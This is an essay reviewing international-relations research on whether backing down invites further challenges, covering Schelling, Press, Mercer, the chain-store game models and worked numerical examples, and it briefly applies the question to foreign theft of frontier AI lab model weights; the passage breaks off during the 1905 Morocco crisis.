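# Does Looking Irresolute Invite Challenges? The Evidence on Reputation, and What It Implies for AI Lab Security

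## The question and the concepts it depends on

In international relations, a state's reputation for resolve is what other governments believe, based on its past conduct, about how far it will go to get or keep what it wants. Governments have long treated this reputation as worth defending, sometimes by war, because they expect a state that backs down once to face more challenges later. Scholars disagree about whether they are right. Some find that states that retreat do attract new challenges, while others hold that leaders weigh an opponent's current power and interests and pay little attention to its record.

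In a broadcast on 1 September 1950, in the third month of the Korean War, President Harry Truman made the case to the American public that irresolution invites challenges. He said other countries had had two choices when North Korea invaded the South. They could limit themselves to diplomatic protests, which he called appeasement, or they could fight. An invasion that succeeded, he said, would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". His evidence was the 1930s, which he had described in a message to Congress that July as a decade in which "aggression unopposed bred more aggression and eventually war". The Truman Library has both texts.

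Truman's "elsewhere" implies that, beyond the loss of South Korea itself, American conduct there would change what hostile governments expected of the United States in other places. Political scientists call this idea the interdependence of commitments, and the economist Thomas Schelling later gave it its best-known defence. It has weighed heavily in decisions about war. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that put the protection of America's reputation at 70 percent of the justification for staying in Vietnam.

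Neither document is evidence of how anyone in Moscow or Beijing reasoned. Truman was asking his listeners to accept armed forces of close to three million, about double the existing number, and restrictions to hold down prices. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) think leaders are right to worry about reputation, but they grant in *Revisiting Reputation* that invoking it may also be an effective way to rally the public.

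### Resolve, reputation and credibility

Resolve is a state's willingness to accept losses and risks, including the risk of war, to get or keep what it wants. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo attribute it to how much the state values what is at stake and how much weight it gives to the losses from fighting. The state's own government knows both better than an opponent does, so the opponent has to guess. Because any government can easily claim to be determined, the opponent looks at what the state has done.

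In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) define a reputation for resolve as a reputation for being unlikely to back down "in a certain class of disputes". Others can therefore expect a state to fight for its borders but give way over distant colonies. They advise anyone who uses the word "reputation" to specify the trait, who is believed to have it, and who believes this. Yuji Maeda writes in *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, that a state's reputation is held by other governments, who may go on holding it long after the facts behind it have changed.

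A state's reputation for resolve can therefore differ from its actual resolve. In 1982 Britain was willing to fight for the Falkland Islands, but its reputation for resolve was weak, at least on colonial questions. Argentina had sought the islands, a British possession, for decades, and its ruling junta decided to invade because it was confident that Britain would not respond with force. According to an account that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote, Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded this from British behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956, and most recently from Rhodesia, where in his view Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. Britain sent a naval task force and retook the islands. The junta also had domestic reasons for wanting a war, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo judge that it probably would not have invaded if it had understood Britain's resolve.

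Credibility is a narrower idea. It is how likely others think a state is to carry out a particular threat or promise. Reputation is only one possible reason to believe a threat. If a state has troops on the border and an obvious reason to use them, its threat can be credible even if it has no record. A state known for stubbornness may still convince nobody when it threatens war over a minor issue.

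### Deterrence before and during a crisis

Deterrence uses threats to preserve the status quo. Dafoe and colleagues contrast it with compellence, which uses threats to change the status quo. General deterrence discourages a challenge before any crisis has begun, while immediate deterrence discourages an attack during a crisis. British general deterrence failed in 1982, when Argentina's junta decided that it could easily take the Falkland Islands.

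The distinction affects where researchers should look for evidence. Costa Méndez reasoned about Suez and Rhodesia before the invasion. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo observe that a study confined to the weeks between the landing and the task force's arrival would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered. They expect the same pattern in other cases, because an opponent knows a state's record before a crisis starts, and once it has started leaders attend to new information, such as which forces are mobilising.

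Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as with a garrison that can hold a beach or a computer network that an intruder cannot enter. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions, prosecution or a counter-attack. Punishment depends more on a reputation for resolve, because the victim must still choose to inflict it when the damage is already done and retaliating may bring further harm. A secure network keeps intruders out whatever they think of its owner's resolve. Military denial falls in between, because a garrison must be willing to fight.

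### Jervis's two models

In a 1976 book, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how misjudgement leads to war, which he restated in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the deterrence model, an aggressor moves when it thinks its opponents are weak in capability or will. It typically underestimates how far states content with the status quo will go to defend it. Those states can encourage this error by proposing compromises that the aggressor takes as a sign of weakness.

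MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes this process in steps. A government makes a concession, believing this will lead to better behaviour. The other side concludes that its threats produced the concession, so it threatens again and asks for more. When the conceding government finally changes course and issues a serious warning, the other side dismisses it and goes too far. In this model, the remedy is to stand firm from the start.

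In the spiral model, firmness causes the danger and conciliation is the remedy. Two states have differences they could settle, but each sees the other as a menace to its vital interests and relies on threats to keep the peace. The threats frighten or anger a state that wanted only security, so it arms or threatens in return. Its opponent decides that the initial pressure was too mild and applies more. Some spirals may not require a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals that grow from the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly takes measures for its own safety that also endanger others.

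The Korean War illustrates both models. Truman's broadcast expresses the deterrence model, and China's intervention later in 1950 illustrates the other. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, according to Jervis, American leaders could see no reason for Chinese alarm and attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

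Jervis did not think either model fully explained the war it was drawn from. Hitler underestimated his opponents, and in the summer of 1939 he doubted that Britain would fight. But Jervis argues that a correct estimate would not have kept the peace, because both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. That weakens the lesson Truman took from the 1930s. Britain and France would have done better to fight earlier, when the military balance favoured them, but that does not mean that looking more resolute would have made fighting unnecessary.

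According to Jervis, people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about the other state's intentions. Concessions tempt a state bent on expansion but may calm one that is afraid. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare adds that concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, when it makes claims it knows are illegitimate, and when it can use what it gains to gain more. A state that wins a strategic province or a stock of weapons may come back with larger demands because it can now take what it couldn't before, even if its opinion of its opponent's will hasn't changed. A second challenge after a retreat therefore does not by itself prove that the retreat damaged a reputation.

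### What "weakness" can mean

A simple calculation shows why a retreat is hard to interpret. Take a state that must either give up something it values at *v* or fight for it, with a probability *p* of winning and a cost of fighting that it counts as *c*. Conceding leaves it with nothing. Fighting is worth *pv* − *c* on average, so the state fights when

*pv* > *c*.

Suppose the stake *v* is worth 100 to a state, its chance *p* of winning is one in two and the cost *c* of fighting is 30. The state fights, because its expected gain of 50 is more than the cost. It would back down if its chance of winning fell to one in four, if the stake were worth only 50 to it, or if it counted the cost as 60. An observer who sees only the retreat learns that *pv* was smaller than *c*, but not whether the state had little power, little interest in the issue or little will. Each of those diagnoses supports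 a different forecast.

A state with little power would probably lose a fight, or could win only with heavy losses. An observer who concludes that a state is weak should expect it to give way wherever it would have to rely on the same forces, until it has rebuilt them. Maeda, writing for NIDS, notes that scholars have studied reputations for capability far less than reputations for resolve, and suggests that Russia's war in Ukraine may have lowered Western opinion of Russian military skill. Observers could reach that judgment without concluding that Russia was unwilling to fight. Jervis goes further and says that a government might rationally enter a war it knows it will lose, to show other states that it will fight even from a weak position. He adds that examples seem rare.

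Little interest means that the state did not care enough about this particular issue. This is closest to what the junta believed about Britain, that it did not value the Falklands enough to fight for them. That belief supports a forecast about other remote colonies, but it is almost no help in predicting how Britain would respond to an attack on Kent.

Little will is a reluctance to bear casualties, expense and risk, whatever the issue. It is the most damaging conclusion an adversary can reach about a state, because it applies to every dispute the state might enter, and Truman's claim about "elsewhere" depends mostly on it. But in the same broadcast, Truman also warned against misjudging American capability. He told would-be aggressors not to repeat the mistake of Hitler and the Japanese generals, who he said had believed that the United States would be unable to use its economic power effectively.

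The dispute about reputation concerns which kind of weakness an adversary infers, and whether it does so from past conduct or present circumstances. Daryl Press, a leading sceptic, argues that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests involved at the time, a method he calls the current calculus. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that contrasting reputation with interests is misleading, because leaders learn an opponent's interests partly from its past conduct. On their account, a leader who says "Britain does not care about the islands" may be describing Britain's reputation without mentioning the history that produced it. Press accepts that using an opponent's record to judge its interests would count as evidence for reputation. The two sides still disagree about how often leaders do this.

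The effects of reputation are hard to measure because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, nobody can observe beliefs directly and leaders have reasons to misstate their own. Selection effects also distort the evidence, since the disputes we observe are the ones that governments chose to enter. A state with a fearsome reputation may face only challengers who are too determined to be deterred, and its record in crises will then make the reputation look useless.

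### The question about AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating that costly training. This makes the weights an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The research organisation RAND has defined a series of security levels that grade the defences a lab might build. A rival can also capture some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training its own model on the outputs without the owner's permission. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

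A foreign government that found an American lab poorly protected could draw several conclusions. It might conclude only that a theft would probably succeed, which would be a failure of deterrence by denial. It might think that Washington doesn't much value the model weights, or that it values them but can't protect them. Or it might infer that a government that leaves them exposed would also be unwilling to punish the thief, and perhaps to defend an ally. This last conclusion requires inferring a state's will from a private company's conduct, which Truman's argument did not. The question is whether foreign governments make that inference or see only a chance to steal.

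## The view that backing down invites further challenges

After 1945 the United States promised to defend distant countries, and it needed its opponents to believe it would go to war for them. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, credits Thomas Schelling with the conceptual answer, that a state makes a commitment more believable by making it impossible or too harmful to break. The harm can be to the state's reputation. If abandoning one country would make an enemy doubt every other American promise, the United States has a strong reason to stay, and the enemy can see that.

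### Schelling's argument

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A threat to fight for one's own territory is credible even if nobody states it, but a threat to fight for somebody else's needs something more to make it credible. Schelling thought that in many places this came from the interdependence of American commitments.

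He then imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California. Soviet leaders would have no reason to think the United States would defend Oregon, Florida or eventually the suburbs of Washington. If the Soviets reached for Texas and the Americans attacked them, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", since by giving up California the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. His point was that a state that yields and later fights has misled its opponent about what it will fight for, and the two can end up in a war that neither expected.

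Small losses matter for the same reason. Schelling compared a hostile government to a child told not to go in the water. The child dips a foot in, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight. A government tests a commitment by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. It calls the incident an accident if it meets resistance. Otherwise it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first occasion as a precedent. No single step is worth a war, so the defender may never find a moment to object. Schelling suggested that a defender who cannot answer every intrusion might still benefit from a reputation for sometimes overreacting.

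This reasoning can lead a state to take a serious risk over an otherwise worthless place. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept Quemoy, an island near the Chinese mainland, after they lost the civil war. Schelling thought the United States might have preferred it to fall to the Communists in 1949. By 1958, with the island under Communist pressure, the United States held that it must not leave under duress. Allies as well as enemies can exploit a great power's concern for its reputation. Chiang had moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, where they could not easily escape, so the United States would have to rescue him if China attacked.

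Schelling called this reputation "face", and he considered it one of the few things worth fighting over. He wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea "to save face", not to save South Korea for its people, and that the result was "undoubtedly worth it". But he also wrote that preserving face is not always worth the sacrifice. He thought a government could not attach its reputation to whatever it chose. If Congress passed a solemn resolution about every small territory, he warned, such resolutions would lose credibility. He doubted that any number of treaties would make the Soviets identify the United States with Pakistan as closely as with Britain, because neither side fully controls what the other expects.

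Schelling based his case on what a sensible opponent ought to infer, and offered little evidence of how Soviet leaders thought. He knew of no decisive evidence, for example, that Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950 had influenced the Russians, Chinese or Koreans. The speech described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and many people later blamed it for the North Korean invasion.

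### How far Schelling took it

John Mitton argues in *Selling Schelling Short* (2015) that later critics tested a cruder theory than Schelling's. Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press each looked for evidence that a state's conduct in one crisis determined how others judged it in the next, regardless of the opponent or issue, and found little. Mitton calls the theory they tested the complete interdependence of commitments. He accepts that some American officials believed it. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during the Vietnam War, warned that if American commitments became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions leading to "our ruin".

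Mitton relies on Schelling's earlier and more general *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which describes a union that negotiates with many employers, including one that has a single plant and deals with no other union. Unlike that employer, the union can convincingly say that a concession here would hurt it in other negotiations. Schelling then considers two parties who will meet again over other matters. Each can tell the other that it must stand firm now because giving way would change how the other judges it in their next negotiation. Mitton argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were in this position. American conduct over Berlin could affect expectations about Formosa, now Taiwan, because the same government in Moscow was watching both.

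On this reading, reputation is one component of credibility, alongside power and interests, and it matters most when the same two states expect to face each other again. Mitton also distinguishes the tactic of pledging a reputation from the question of whether conduct toward one opponent actually changes what others expect. The union's claim can sway the employer it is bargaining with if that employer believes the union cares about its reputation, even if other employers would learn nothing from the outcome. The claim becomes less plausible if the union repeatedly concedes.

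Mitton accepts that reputation can carry over somewhat to other opponents if the crises are closely alike. He thinks American threats against Syria over chemical weapons in 2013 could have informed Iran's estimate of American threats over its nuclear programme. He rejects the idea that the threats against Syria determined American credibility in Ukraine.

The rereading fits the 1956 essay better than it fits parts of the 1966 chapter. Schelling wrote that when China attacked India in 1962, the United States had reasons to help besides protecting India and restraining China, such as reassuring other Asian governments and preserving confidence in its deterrent "all the way around the world to Europe". He also quoted an ancient story in which Rome fails to defend its ally Saguntum against Hannibal, and another Spanish people, the Volciani, then refuse a Roman alliance, citing Saguntum. These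 audiences are much wider than a single adversary, though the Volciani were judging Rome's loyalty more than its resolve. Mitton is right that Schelling cared most about what Soviet and Chinese leaders thought. But limiting the argument to one continuing opponent does not limit it much geographically when that opponent is a superpower.

### What a concession reveals

Economists and political scientists have since formalized the argument. They start from the premise that a defender's resolve is private information, which a challenger can only guess at. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in *Revisiting Reputation*, the challenger therefore faces a trade-off, because a larger demand gains more if the defender accepts but also makes a fight more likely. Whatever the demand, defenders with low resolve accept it and those with high resolve refuse, so later challengers can infer from the response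 which kind of defender they face.

Suppose the most that a defender would give up without fighting lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that a challenger gains nothing from a fight. A demand of *d* brings an average gain of

*d* × (1 − *d*/100),

which is highest when *d* is 50 and then equals 25. If the defender accepts, its limit must be at least 50. The next challenger can ask for 50 and be sure of getting it. If the defender refuses, its limit is below 50, and the next challenger does best by asking for only 25, for an average gain of 12.5.

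The concession raises the value of a challenge from 25 to 50, so a government that would have to spend 30 to start a crisis now has a reason to start one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo predict that states that would have made a challenge anyway will demand more, and that other states that would have stayed out will decide a challenge is worthwhile.

But this defender answers the first demand as if there will never be a second. A defender that thinks ahead might refuse something it would otherwise gladly concede, to avoid the demands that would follow. Whether this is rational turned out to be a difficult question.

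### The chain-store models

Economists studied this question while debating price wars. In one hypothetical case, a chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival opens, the chain can share the market or cut its prices so far that both lose money. Sharing is more profitable in any one town. Intuitively, though, the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

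The German game theorist Reinhard Selten argued in 1978 that fully rational players who knew each other's payoffs would not behave this way. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. A price war in the second-last town would lose money without changing what happens in the last one, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning works backwards to the first town, and every rival, foreseeing this, enters. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that the next rival would still expect the chain to share even if it had fought every rival so far.

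If governments were like Selten's players, defending a worthless island to impress others would be pointless. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) restored the common-sense answer by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing. A strong chain always fights, so if the chain ever shares, rivals take this as proof that it is weak, and nothing it does later changes their minds. A weak chain can avoid this by fighting too, and it is willing to do so while enough towns remain.

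Even a small chance that the chain is strong can keep rivals out. A rival that would break even if the chance of a price war were one in two stays out whenever the probability it gives to a strong chain is greater than (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. With ten towns left, a probability of one in a thousand would be enough. Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which the probability starts at one in ten, and every rival stays out until only three towns remain. The rival in the third-last town enters, and a weak chain fights it one time in three. If the chain does fight, the next rival raises its estimate that the chain is strong from 1/10 to 1/4.

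Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. The chain will pay more to keep its reputation if it expects to use it more often. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that something like this happened in the American coffee trade. Procter & Gamble met fierce price wars when it took its Folger's brand into eastern markets against Maxwell House, and the price wars may have been central to its decision not to enter New York City.

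These models are the best theoretical support for the view that backing down is dangerous. They show why a government with no taste for fighting might rationally fight over something that isn't worth the fight. They also suggest another reason why evidence is hard to find, which is that an effective reputation may leave historians few fights to study. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as the rivals' doubts become very small, the chain can still deter entry but almost never has to start a price war.

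In a second version of their model, Kreps and Wilson give the rival a reputation to protect too. Both firms may then keep fighting, each hoping the other will give up first, even when both will almost certainly lose money in the short run. Two governments that followed Schelling's advice could get stuck in the same kind of fight over an island neither wanted.

### A numerical example

A strong chain store never gives way, so one concession is conclusive. Real governments are less consistent. Suppose a defender is either resolute or irresolute, and observers think each is equally likely. Resolute states stand firm in 90 percent of disputes and irresolute ones in 20 percent. Before anything has happened, the chance that the defender will stand firm is

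0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

A challenger gains 1 if the defender yields and loses 2 if the defender stands firm. If *q* is the chance that the defender stands firm, the challenger's average gain is (1 − *q*) − 2*q*, or 1 − 3*q*, so a challenge is worthwhile only when *q* is below one third. When *q* is 0.55, this challenger does not challenge.

Now suppose the defender backs down in a dispute with someone else. A resolute state would have done this 10 percent of the time and an irresolute one 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the defender is resolute becomes

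(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

| | Chance the defender is resolute | Chance it stands firm next time | Challenger's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any dispute | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| After one retreat | 0.11 | 0.28 | +0.17 |
| After one firm response | 0.82 | 0.77 | −1.32 |

One retreat makes a challenge worthwhile for an ordinary challenger, while one firm response makes it much less attractive than it was at the start. The first dispute must have come from a challenger with more at stake, since an ordinary one would not have acted when the chance of firmness was 0.55. For example, a state that stood to gain 3 and lose 2 would challenge whenever that chance was below 0.6. If the defender gives way to one unusually eager opponent, it attracts others that it had been deterring without effort.

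### The assumptions behind the result

In the example, the defender is the same type of state in both disputes. Kreps and Wilson likewise fix the chain's payoffs for the whole game. But governments fall, armies rebuild and public opinion changes. Suppose the challenger thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the defender has changed so much that its record no longer applies. The chance that the defender will stand firm is then 0.75 × 0.28 + 0.25 × 0.55, or about 0.35, which is just above one third, so the challenge is no longer worthwhile. For the same reason, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect the effect of a retreat to fade with time.

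The disputes must also resemble each other. The same calculation applies if the challenger sees a one-in-four chance that the new dispute is of a different kind, in which the earlier retreat is no guide. Milgrom and Roberts build resemblance into their model, in which rivals suspect that the chain follows rules that make it repeat its past behaviour in similar circumstances. The opponent can change, however. Kreps and Wilson get identical results whether the chain faces a series of rivals or one rival with repeated chances to enter. The formal logic therefore applies to disputes with new opponents as well as to the continuing rivalries that Mitton singles out, though two disputes with the same opponent will often have more in common. Scholars disagree about how much resemblance is enough in practice.

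Finally, observers have to see the retreat and draw the same conclusion from it. Each rival in the chain-store models knows every earlier move. Schelling noted in 1956 that a negotiator can pledge a reputation only if others will learn both the opening position and the outcome.

Observers can interpret even a public retreat in different ways. Suppose they think the defender was in such a bad position that a resolute state would have stood firm only half the time. The retreat then lowers their estimate of the chance that the defender is resolute only to 0.38, and of the chance that it will stand firm in the next ordinary dispute to about 0.47, which is still enough to deter a challenge. The effect of a retreat also depends on what observers believed beforehand. An observer who was 90 percent sure that the defender was resolute would still expect it to stand firm with a probability of 0.57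 after one retreat. A second retreat would lower that probability to 0.29, which would make a challenge worthwhile.

Governments that have to give way try to influence how others interpret it. Schelling advised negotiators to find an "excuse", preferably a new interpretation of the original commitment that the adversary would accept. He thought the Soviet Union attempted something similar in 1962. In September it warned that an attack on Cuba would start a war. In October President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island and addressed his demands directly to Moscow. The next day the Soviet government accused the United States of piracy and of dictating to Cuba, but did not directly address Kennedy's demand that the missiles be removed. Schelling read this as an attempt to shrink a Soviet commitment by treating the crisis as a Caribbean matter. He doubted that words alone could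 do this, because a commitment that a government could cancel by announcement would have been worthless to begin with.

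## The view that past weakness counts for little

Schelling's critics accept that governments worry about looking weak and that some have gone to war over it, but they doubt that opponents pay as much attention to a state's record as its leaders fear. When these scholars read what leaders said and wrote while judging an adversary, they found few references to whether that adversary had backed down before.

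Scholars who think past weakness counts for little explain this in different ways. Daryl Press thinks leaders in a crisis judge a threat by present power and interests. Jonathan Mercer thinks people explain away an adversary's retreat because it pleases them. Ted Hopf studied what Soviet leaders learned from American defeats in the Third World. Shiping Tang argues that reputations for resolve cannot form between states that have no government above them.

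### Press and the current calculus

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press tests two theories of how leaders decide whether to believe a threat. According to the past actions theory, they look at whether the state has carried out its threats before. According to the current calculus theory, they look at whether the state has the power to carry out this threat without unacceptable losses, and whether it has enough at stake to want to. Under the second theory, leaders will believe a state that has bluffed five times if it now has the forces and the motive to act.

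*Credibility and War Powers* (2014), an essay by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, describes two further theories that Press considered. Under the "never again" theory, a state's retreat makes its next threat more believable, because everyone understands that the state cannot risk retreating again. Under the "ingrained lessons" theory, leaders generalise from their own country's history, so a government whose past opponents backed down expects its current opponent to back down too.

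Press went to the archives partly because he distrusted the statistics. He points out that "aggressors disproportionately challenge those they expect will back down". A count of past crises therefore includes too many defenders who looked weak for reasons other than a past retreat, such as a small army. If such a state backs down and challengers return, they may be responding to its small army rather than to its retreat.

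Press's cases should be especially favourable to the past actions theory because, as Sitaraman notes, the same governments faced each other several times within a few years over much the same issues. Press suggests that leaders still don't use an opponent's record because the stakes are so high. A rule of thumb such as "they backed down last time" may do for minor business, but a government that might be at war next month has reason to study the situation in detail. This explanation limits his claim to military crises. Press includes that limit himself, writing in a passage quoted by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that past behaviour does not drive a country's credibility, "at least during crises".

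### German judgments of Britain and France, 1938–39

Germany sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and annexed Austria in March 1938. Britain and France did not use force either time. At Munich in September 1938 they agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the fortified border region of Czechoslovakia, and in March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. If the past actions theory is right, German leaders should have taken British and French threats less seriously after each of these events.

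Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, argues that German leaders judged Allied threats by the military balance rather than by what Britain and France had done before, which they almost never mentioned. They believed the threats while the balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, illustrates the earlier attitude. In the summer of 1938, despite Allied inaction over the Rhineland and Austria, he warned that attacking Czechoslovakia would bring in Britain and France and end in a German defeat. He resigned when Hitler would not change course.

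For 1939, however, both theories predict a fall in Allied credibility, because the Allies had retreated again at Munich and Germany had become stronger, partly through what it gained there. Press therefore has to rely on the reasons German leaders gave, and from these he reaches a different verdict on appeasement from Truman's. He thinks it was a bad policy because it let Germany increase its power, but he does not think it damaged the credibility of later British and French threats.

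### The "worms" of Munich

A famous remark by Hitler seems to contradict Press. On 22 August 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, he told his senior commanders, "Our enemies are little worms. I saw them in Munich." Harvard Law School has published an English text of the speech, a document from the Nuremberg trials, as *Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland*. People who believe that retreats destroy credibility have treated the line as proof.

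Press answers that German leaders' deliberations, taken as a whole, were about military strength. Much of the speech supports him. Hitler told the generals that Britain had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, could send at most three divisions to the Continent and would not have a much stronger navy before 1941 or 1942. He called French artillery antiquated. He thought a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east, and he considered it impossible for the French to attack from the Maginot Line, their border fortifications. He said most of these advantages would be gone in two or three years, so it was better to fight now. The remark about worms comes late in the speech, in a passage about his pact with Stalin.

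But the speech contains more about the past than that one line. Hitler recalled that his most dangerous step had been entering "the neutral zone" (the Rhineland), and that a warning had reached him through France a week beforehand. He said he had always taken great risks in the conviction that they might succeed. That sounds like the ingrained lessons theory, though it also comes close to the past actions theory because France was again the opponent. He described British and French leaders as below average, with no "men of action" among them, and said he had seen them at Munich. This is a judgment of character based on past conduct, which Press says leaders rarely make.

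It is hard to tell from one speech how much past weakness counts. A State Department translation, published as *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, has "small fry" instead of "little worms", which suggests insignificance more than cowardice. Hitler also began by saying he wanted to strengthen his listeners' confidence, so the speech is weak evidence of what he privately believed. It may be better evidence about the generals, since Hitler evidently thought they needed to hear about guns and divisions as well as a sneer about Munich.

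He thought the West would very probably stay out, but Britain and France declared war on 3 September. Press's theory is about how leaders reach a judgment, and a leader who looks only at power and interests can misjudge both. A Duck of Minerva reader who had reviewed Press's book gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who invaded Kuwait in 1990 and badly overestimated how well his army would withstand an American-led attack.

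### Berlin and Cuba

Berlin is a harder test for the past actions theory, because the two theories make opposite predictions about it. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the United States, Britain and France six months to leave West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany, and threatened to cut off their access to the city. He let the deadline pass without acting, then did the same with another he set in 1961. The past actions theory predicts that Western leaders would by then have stopped taking him seriously. But Soviet nuclear forces were growing in the same years, so the current calculus theory predicts that they would take him more seriously.

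For his doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press studied American and British archives from 1958 to 1962 and found that Soviet credibility grew. According to Sitaraman, British and American leaders almost never mentioned Khrushchev's record of bluffing. By October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, American leaders strongly believed that he would not back down if they took action there, and they feared that he would respond by attacking West Berlin.

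Khrushchev withdrew the missiles and left Berlin alone. President Kennedy's advisers might have forecast better if they had thought more about the lapsed deadlines. But nobody can know how Khrushchev would have responded to an air strike instead of a naval quarantine.

Growing Soviet power could have hidden an effect of the record, so the rise in Soviet credibility does not by itself prove that there was none. Under the simple rule used earlier, a state fights when its chance of winning, *p*, multiplied by the value of the stake, *v*, is greater than the cost, *c*. Suppose that Western leaders in 1958 put the Soviet cost at 30 and the Soviet chance of winning at 0.4. They don't know how much Moscow values Berlin and think any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Moscow will then carry out its threat only if *v* is above 75, so they see a 25 percent chance that it will.

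When the deadline passes, they learn that *v* is no higher than 75. By 1961 the Soviet Union is stronger and its chance of winning has risen to 0.6, so it will act if *v* is above 50. One third of the range from 0 to 75 lies above 50. The threat is more credible than in 1958, but less credible than it would have been if Khrushchev had never bluffed.

| | Moscow acts if *v* is above | Chance that it acts |
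|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 75 | 25% |
| 1961, if observers ignore the lapsed deadline | 50 | 50% |
| 1961, if observers learn from it | 50 | 33% |

Credibility rises either way. Press also needs the documents to show that Western leaders ignored the record, and his main evidence is that the documents hardly mention the earlier bluffs. That counts against the "never again" theory too, which would explain a rise in credibility only if leaders had the earlier retreats in mind. Western leaders may not, however, have thought of a lapsed deadline as a retreat. Khrushchev dropped the first deadline after the Western powers had agreed to talks, and they could have seen this as ordinary bargaining.

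Press concludes that countries "should not fight to build a reputation for credibility". In his view, a threat is credible if and only if it serves a substantial interest and the state has enough power behind it. After reports that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, he and his Dartmouth colleague Jennifer Lind applied this view to President Obama's warning that such use would cross a "red line". They wrote in *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) that it "strains credulity" to think North Korea's Kim Jong Un would see American reluctance to intervene in Syria as permission to conquer a major American ally.

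That example is an easier case for his view than the ones he studied in the archives. Syria and South Korea differ so much in their importance to the United States that even a firm believer in reputation might expect little to carry over from one to the other. The Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961 were part of the same dispute, so a believer in reputation would expect more to carry over between them.

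### Mercer's theory of character and circumstance

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer tests deterrence theory against a prediction from social psychology research on how people explain each other's behaviour. Deterrence theory, as he understands it, predicts that observers will think a state irresolute if it yields and resolute if it stands firm. Mercer argues instead that observers attribute behaviour they dislike to the actor's character, and behaviour they like to the actor's circumstances, including pressure the observers themselves applied.

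He defines a reputation as a judgment of someone's character that others use to predict what that person will do next. An observer who explains an act by circumstances has not formed such a judgment, because the circumstances may be different next time. When an adversary retreats, its opponents are pleased, and they conclude that it was outnumbered or that their own threats worked, not that it is timid. When it stands firm, they are displeased, and they decide that it is stubborn or aggressive by nature. Allies usually want a state to stand firm, so they explain its firmness by circumstances and its retreats by its character.

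| Observer | If the state stands firm | If the state backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Unwelcome, so a matter of character: a reputation for firmness can form | Welcome, so a matter of circumstances: no reputation for weakness |
| Ally | Welcome, so a matter of circumstances: no reputation for firmness | Unwelcome, so a matter of character: a reputation for weakness can form |

The bottom row is discouraging for a state that protects others. In his paper for NIDS, Maeda gives the example of an ally that attributes its protector's help to something external, such as the ally's own economic value, and so gives the protector no credit for resolve. If the protector ever fails to help, the ally attributes this to inner weakness. The protector may therefore end up with a reputation for weakness among the countries it defends, whatever it does.

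### The crises of 1905 to 1911

Mercer tests his theory on three crises before the First World War. The first began in 1905, when Germany challenged French plans to take control of Morocco and Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to declare his support for Moroccan independence. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, wanted to resist Germany and had to resign. Germany then insisted on an international conference, which met at Algeciras in 1906. Only Austria-Hungary firmly supported Germany there, and Germany accepted terms that favoured France.

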